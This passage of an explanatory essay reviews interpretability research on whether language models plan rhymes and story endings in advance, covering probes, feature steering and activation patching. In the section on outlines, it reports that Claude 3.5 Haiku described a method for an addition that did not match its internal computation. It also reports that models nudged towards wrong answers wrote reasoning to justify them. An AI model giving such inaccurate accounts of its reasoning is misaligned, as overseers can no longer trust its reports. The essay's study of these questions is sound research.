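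This is good evidence that a model can produce the rarer rhymes, but weaker evidence that it could use them well on request. Random sampling will produce some unusual pairs by chance in over 70,000 poems per model. Some of the rare words were plainly mistakes, such as "unrelentless", and the study didn't assess the quality of the poems.

Asking for originality has mixed results. Of the rewordings that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, asking models to write as a poet known for startling imagery had the largest effect. When the researchers pooled the models, the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings varied rose from about 44 to 120. Longer answers can't explain this, since that request produced the shortest ones. Like the other rewordings, though, it may have added few or no new ideas, and the researchers didn't measure quality. D K and Hatzel found that neither a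 higher temperature nor telling models what to avoid did much to make stories less alike.

The answers to Parikh's request for "an unusual fruit" suggest one reason for these mixed results. The 44 models named 12 different fruits, compared with four when asked just for a fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Asking for an unusual fruit had replaced one set of favourites with another, so someone who knew the new favourites could predict these answers fairly well too.

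Those results are for particular requests and don't set a limit on what the models can write. A user who supplies an odd situation, a setting and a narrator has ruled out most of the defaults, so tests of requests without such details are little help in predicting what the model will write.

Schapiro and colleagues changed the models' weights rather than the prompt. They compared which weights were most active for prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", then strengthened those that mattered only for the creative prompts. On the Divergent Association Task, the ten words each model gave most often fell from 25.5% to about 15% of its answers. In two other tasks, people judged the modified models' ideas more original, though the uses they proposed for everyday objects were less practical. Accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell by about three percentage points. The models could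 evidently produce a wider range of words without further training, and a forecaster who relied on word counts from the unmodified models would now predict words such as "xylophone" too often.

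## Whether models settle structural choices before writing them

If the brother drowns in nine stories out of ten, the model might represent the drowning before it starts writing, or it might arrive at it one sentence at a time. A tally of the stories can't distinguish these processes, because either could produce that rate.

If a model settles on an ending before writing it, a researcher could find the representation of that ending, use it to forecast how the story ends, and also forecast what would happen if someone removed it. If the model doesn't, a forecast made before the story begins could rest only on a correlation between requests and endings, rather than on an understanding of the model. Some researchers have predicted later parts of a text from a model's internal activity and conclude that models plan ahead. Others reply that a model can contain information that has no effect on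 what it writes. Most of the evidence comes from rhyming couplets, because a program can check whether two words rhyme and because a good rhyme often needs a line that leads up to it.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for the token, called activations, and attention lets later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones. If a model has settled something about text it hasn't written yet, the activations should contain some trace of it.

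Researchers look for such traces with probes. They collect activations from many prompts, record what the model wrote after each one, and train the probe on these pairs. The simplest kind of probe, which Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use to predict rhymes, computes:

probabilities of the later word = softmax(W × h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and softmax turns the probe's scores into probabilities, as it does for the model's own scores. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the later word, but the model may not be using that information.

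Individual units inside a model tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network that represents the model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They name each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. For example, they would call a feature that responds mainly to mentions of rabbits the "rabbit" feature, although the name is only their interpretation.

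To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. They can suppress a feature, push the activations towards a chosen concept (steering), or replace the activations at one token with those from a different prompt (patching). They then compare what the model goes on to write with what it writes normally. Only this comparison tests the kind of dependence that Woodward requires of an explanation.

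### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a second network with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and had it take the most likely token at every step. It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

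Lindsey and colleagues traced what had caused the word "rabbit" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing sensible words and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

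The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line. They activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

These are examples of forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to the later one.

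Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without an injection, the model ended the second line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Few people would have predicted "green" without knowing about the intervention, but the word fits naturally at the end of a line about a meadow.

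But "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme. This shows that these features can control a line, but not that the model normally uses them to choose its endings. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that it does, because this removed something that was already active. One of the successes listed for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the injected features represented the animal as much as the word.

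The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not have planned those lines. They write that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are a biased sample. A forecaster therefore can't assume that every line has a planned ending that these tools can find.

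### Reading a story's animal from the prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claimed more broadly that a model's activity at the end of a prompt already contains information about its whole response. They trained probes to predict six properties of responses by eight open models, four chat models and their corresponding base models. Two of these properties are relevant to fiction: the length of the response and the animal that appears in a story.

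For the animal task, the researchers gave a model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. After a sentence about a big car named Dependable, for example, one model had the car meet a chatty parrot on the highway. They kept the four animals each model chose most often and used the probe to predict which of them would appear.

The probes did better than random guessing on every categorical property. For the chat models, the probes' length predictions also correlated strongly with the actual lengths. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes.

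These results don't show how well anyone could forecast a model's ordinary stories, where one animal might dominate and many others might appear. The researchers made the four animals equally common, which prevents a probe from succeeding just by naming the most common one. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time, and a forecaster who knows only that the animals are equally common has an expected log loss of 2 bits. A probe that was right 65% of the time, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other three animals, would reduce this to about 1.5 bits.

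Random guessing is also a low baseline. If the first sentence mentions a pond, a reader who knows nothing about the model might guess that a duck will appear. Some of the examples also contained part of the response, because the researchers added texts cut off a few tokens before the animal's name. These texts can't explain the whole result, since the probes were also accurate at the very start of the response. Their accuracy fell in the middle and rose again closer to the animal's name.

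The most important limitation is that Dong and colleagues always had the model take its most likely token, so each prompt led to exactly one response. If someone instead samples fifty stories from one prompt, the activations at the end of the prompt are the same for all fifty, so a probe that reads them must make the same prediction every time. It can't predict which stories will have a parrot and which a duck, but at best how often each will appear. Dong and colleagues suggest training probes to predict these proportions but leave this to future work.

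### Why decoding a word does not show planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that Dong and colleagues haven't shown planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict which number will come ten steps later, even though the model only has to add two each time. They also cite earlier evidence that probes can detect information that a model doesn't use.

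One proposal sets two causal conditions for planning. The same internal representation must produce both forward planning, more than one token ahead, and backward planning.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was called.

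To test Dong and colleagues' result, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal task with an intervention. They took two prompts that led to different animals and, in every layer, replaced the activations at the first prompt's last token with those from the second prompt's last token. If the model had settled on the animal by that token, it should then have written the second prompt's animal. In every model they tested, this happened in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal usually didn't change. Yet for Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues studied, the probe had scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

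This is strong evidence that the information the probe detected had little influence on the choice. Something in the prompt may still have determined the animal, because the model could draw on every earlier token, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might be involved. They add that the words before the animal rarely point to it in particular. One continuation describes "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

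Hanna and Ameisen found planning on a very small scale in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the word after it will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". The smallest model always chose "a", while the largest got over 80% of the "an" cases right. Setting the features for the planned word to zero made a correct "an" less probable, and multiplying them by five made "an" more probable in cases that a model had got wrong.

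The results for couplets were more mixed. The researchers gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines and had them write the second. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so they had some representation of the rhyme before they wrote the second line, and it influenced the rhyme they produced.

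The rest of the line showed little sign of leading up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each steered line and from the original line, then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce that rhyme in either case. Inside the larger models, they found a mechanism that looks more like improvisation than planning. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end cause the model to attend to the end of the first line, which supplies the sound to match. They occasionally found something closer to a plan, such as a "night" feature that became active before the model wrote "in the night", but it covered only a short phrase.

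### The same question in other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They used no features. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they computed:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for lines that rhyme with "pain" − average activations for lines that rhyme with "sick")

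They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line and sampled 50 second lines for each test prompt. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In all but the models that were worst at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as a correct rhyme normally did.

The rest of the line often changed too. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues measured this effect by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. Every model restored the right rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been steered, the models filled in the new rhyme at about the same rate. The researchers conclude that models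 with as few as 1 billion weights plan in this way.

Subject matter may explain part of this effect. Lines that end in "light" or "night" are often about light or darkness, so a vector made from the average of such lines could change the subject of the next line as well as its rhyme. But a similar effect appeared in answers to questions. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart", for example, also made it less likely to write "an" beforehand and more likely to write "a". A change of subject is a less plausible explanation of this result.

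Ma and Rui distinguish between places where a probe can read the coming rhyme and places where changing the activations changes the rhyme. They studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the rhyme much better at the line break than at the tokens that followed. But replacing the activations at the line break with those from another prompt redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where up to 63% of sampled lines took the other prompt's rhyme. The uncertainty range for that figure is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts.

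In the other models, patching the last word of the first line worked well, but patching the line break did almost nothing. These models evidently kept using the rhyme word, even though a probe could find the same information at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui identified five attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, that carry this information from the rhyme word to the line break. These five heads produced about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break.

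In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) searched four much smaller open models, with up to 2.6 billion weights, for the planning that Lindsey and colleagues had reported. Steering at the line break had a strong effect, but only on the next word. When Jacopin injected "around" into one version of Gemma 2 2B, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ended with the poem's original rhyme.

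Jacopin's most informative test replaced all the activations at a line break, so it didn't depend on having found the right features. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word, which set a different rhyme. Gemma 2 2B wrote the next line of one poem with the line-break activations from the other. The new line matched the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. That difference could easily be chance, and the test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the two line breaks did differ, so the model had some information there about the preceding word, but that information hardly affected the rhyme.

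### Why the studies disagree

The studies contradict one another less than their conclusions suggest, because they intervened in different places and counted different things as planning.

| Study | Models | Where intervening changed the rhyme | Did earlier words lead up to the new ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion weights | End of the first line | Seldom |
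| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion | Last word in all; line break mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Yes, more than chance would explain |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70 billion | Last word; line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not the main question |
| Jacopin | Four open models, up to 2.6 billion | Just before the rhyme; not the line break | No |

Intervening on the last word of the first line is much like editing the poem. If someone changes "ten" to "eight" in the stanza about the keeper, any model that rhymes will look for a different rhyme, even if it doesn't start looking until the end of the rhyming line. An effect at the last word therefore doesn't show whether the model planned the rhyme or found it late. An effect at the line break is more informative, because it means the model has carried the rhyme forward to a token with no sound of its own. The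 three studies of open models that tested the line break are broadly consistent. Maar and colleagues also found that the line break mattered in Gemma 3 27B, and neither they nor Ma and Rui found a comparable effect in the Qwen3 or Llama models.

The two teams probably disagree about backward planning because they tested it differently. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could use it to find a rhyme regardless of how well the second line led to that rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any remaining tendency towards the rhyme had to come from the second. Their test can detect a weak influence from the second line that Hanna and Ameisen's would hide. Both teams could be right if the words in the middle of the second line make the rhyme somewhat more likely but contribute less than the first line does.

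A model may also settle on a rhyme without settling on a word. If it has represented only the sound "-ight", it hasn't yet chosen between "night" and "light". Most of the experiments on open models measured whether a line ended with the right sound, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words, which would let a forecaster predict more precisely.

They also used a different method, starting from a word the model had produced and tracing its causes back to the line break. Jacopin didn't have the tools to do this for the small models and instead searched for features that directly push the output towards a rhyming word. That search could miss a plan that the model represents in another way. The patching experiment largely removes this objection, but only for Gemma 2 2B.

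Size may account for some of the remaining difference, and Jacopin treats the negative result as limiting the earlier finding's scope rather than refuting it. But size can't be the only factor, because the line break mattered in Gemma 2 9B and not in Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly eight times as large. Model design and training must also matter. Nobody has run these tests on the leading models of 2026, and a forecaster has to check where a particular model represents the rhyme before relying on a mechanism found in another.

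### From a couplet to a story

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. The end of a 260-token lighthouse story is about thirty times that distance from the request. A request for a couplet also establishes that the lines must rhyme and roughly where, but a story request usually leaves open whether anyone drowns.

Ma and Rui ran the same kind of probe on ordinary text, with no rhyme to plan for. Eight tokens ahead, the probe predicted words no better than a guess based only on word frequency. This makes long-range plans for exact words look unlikely in general, but a model could still settle that a character will drown without settling the words that describe the drowning.

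*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to this question by using probes to predict the type of a coming event, such as a social one, instead of a word. In four open models, the probes could predict event types several events ahead. But they reliably did better than predictors that saw only the text when predicting the next event, not later ones. Dong and colleagues' work lacked this comparison. A program trained on many stories can learn that a quarrel often leads to a reconciliation, and a probe that does no better may have found only the same pattern.

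The researchers also steered OLMo, an open model, along a direction taken from the probe for social events. They could make such events more or less common in its stories, though stronger steering harmed the writing. Because they intervened throughout the story, the steering may have influenced each event separately without changing any plan. They don't claim to have shown that the model's activity at one point determines the next event.

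Random sampling limits how much a model can settle in advance. By the end of the request, the brother could have a 90% chance of drowning, but the ending of a particular story would still depend on which words are sampled. If the word "storm" in the second sentence raises that chance to 99%, a large part of the choice happens there, and a forecaster who looks inside the model before then will miss it.

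Current evidence suggests that a researcher who has studied a suitable model can predict some of its rhymes from a mechanism that helps produce them. Nobody has yet shown such a mechanism for story endings, so predictions of an ending from the request still rely on patterns in earlier stories.

These results may also understate what newer models do. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the model always sees the correct preceding words and never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. Developers now also do a good deal of training that rewards a model for whole texts it has written. This might make planning more useful, but that is only a hypothesis.

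### Outlines in a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for a story this may include an outline. If the brother drowns in the outline, a reader can predict the drowning without using a probe. Maar and colleagues call this kind of written planning explicit, as opposed to implicit planning, which exists only in a model's activations.

The outline's tokens are sampled too, so some of the uncertainty about the ending may be resolved before the story begins. Suppose the brother drowns in 90% of stories, and the outline states his fate correctly 99% of the time, whether he drowns or not. A forecaster who always gives drowning a 90% chance would have an expected log loss of 0.47 bits. Reading the outline and giving 99% to the fate it states would reduce that to about 0.08 bits. But the outline would improve the forecast by giving away the answer,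 as some explanations do.

Some methods make it almost inevitable that the story will match the reasoning. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) includes a prompt that has a model consider its reader, make a plan and usually write a draft before the final text. It also requires the thought process to correspond precisely to part of the finished writing. A story that matches the reasoning may therefore show only that the model followed the prompt. A forecaster who has seen a full draft also has hardly anything left to predict.

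An outline may also misrepresent how the model reached its choice. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. But inside the model, they found one process that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. Maar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models nudged towards a wrong answer wrote reasoning to justify it. An outline could similarly justify an ending that the request had already made very likely.

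Unlike an explanation written afterwards, an outline is in the text that the model reads as it writes the story, so it can influence the ending even if it poorly describes what came before it. A researcher could measure this influence by changing "drowns" to "survives" in the outline and sampling new stories. If the brother survived in nearly all of them, the outline would be controlling the ending. If he still drowned in most, the outline would be closer to a report of a choice that had some other cause.

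As of October 2026, no published study seems to have done this for fiction. The nearest evidence is about variety. D K and Hatzel compared stories from versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1 that reason before answering with stories from versions that don't. Qwen3's stories were somewhat more alike when it reasoned first, with a similarity score of 89.8 instead of 83.5, but the researchers found little meaningful difference in variety overall. This doesn't show whether the stories follow their outlines, because stories that do could be varied or alike, depending on how varied the outlines are.

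### A forecast made before the intervention

To better test whether a model settles an ending early, researchers could forecast the effect of an intervention before making it. They could start with several hundred requests for stories in which a brother is missing at sea, sample many stories from each, and have people who don't know the purpose of the study label the endings. They would use half of the requests to look for activity in the model at the end of the prompt that predicts how often the brother drowns. They would also decide how strongly to suppress that activity.

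Researchers need to fix details such as the steering strength and the injected feature before seeing the results, because otherwise they might find support for almost any theory. Small choices can change the result enormously. Jacopin found that the best steering strength varied from 1 to 25 across combinations of model and features. In one model, injecting a different feature changed the increase in a word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold.

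For the other half of the requests, the researchers would publish a forecast, for example that suppressing the activity at the last token of the prompt will reduce the share of drownings from 90% to 40%, while an equally strong change in a random direction will leave it near 90%. They would then sample 500 stories under each condition. With that many stories, if the true share were 40%, the measured share would seldom differ from it by more than about 4 percentage points.

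Suppose the brother drowned in 45% of the stories after the suppression. The forecast of 40% would have an expected log loss less than 0.01 bits above the floor, while a forecast of no change would be about 0.9 bits above it. The request would be the same in both conditions, so someone who knew only which requests usually lead to drownings would have no reason to forecast the drop. A successful forecast would therefore require knowledge of what happens inside the model.

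The intervention should affect only one token, since intervening throughout the story could change the ending without changing any earlier choice. The researchers should also check that the stories still make sense, because a damaged model might write fewer drownings by losing track of the brother. To test for backward planning, they could remove the request and the last paragraph from each story written under the intervention and have the unaltered model write a new ending. If the brother survived more often in these endings than in endings written for ordinary stories, the intervention must have changed the middle of the story in a way that prepared for his survival.

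If the forecast failed, the activity the probe found might only correlate with the drowning, or the model might represent the ending in several places at once. The researchers could partly distinguish these possibilities by patching the activations at more of the prompt's tokens. They could also repeat the intervention after each paragraph, with a new forecast each time. If the intervention had no effect at the end of the request but halved the number of drownings after the second paragraph, the model probably settles the brother's fate somewhere between those two points.
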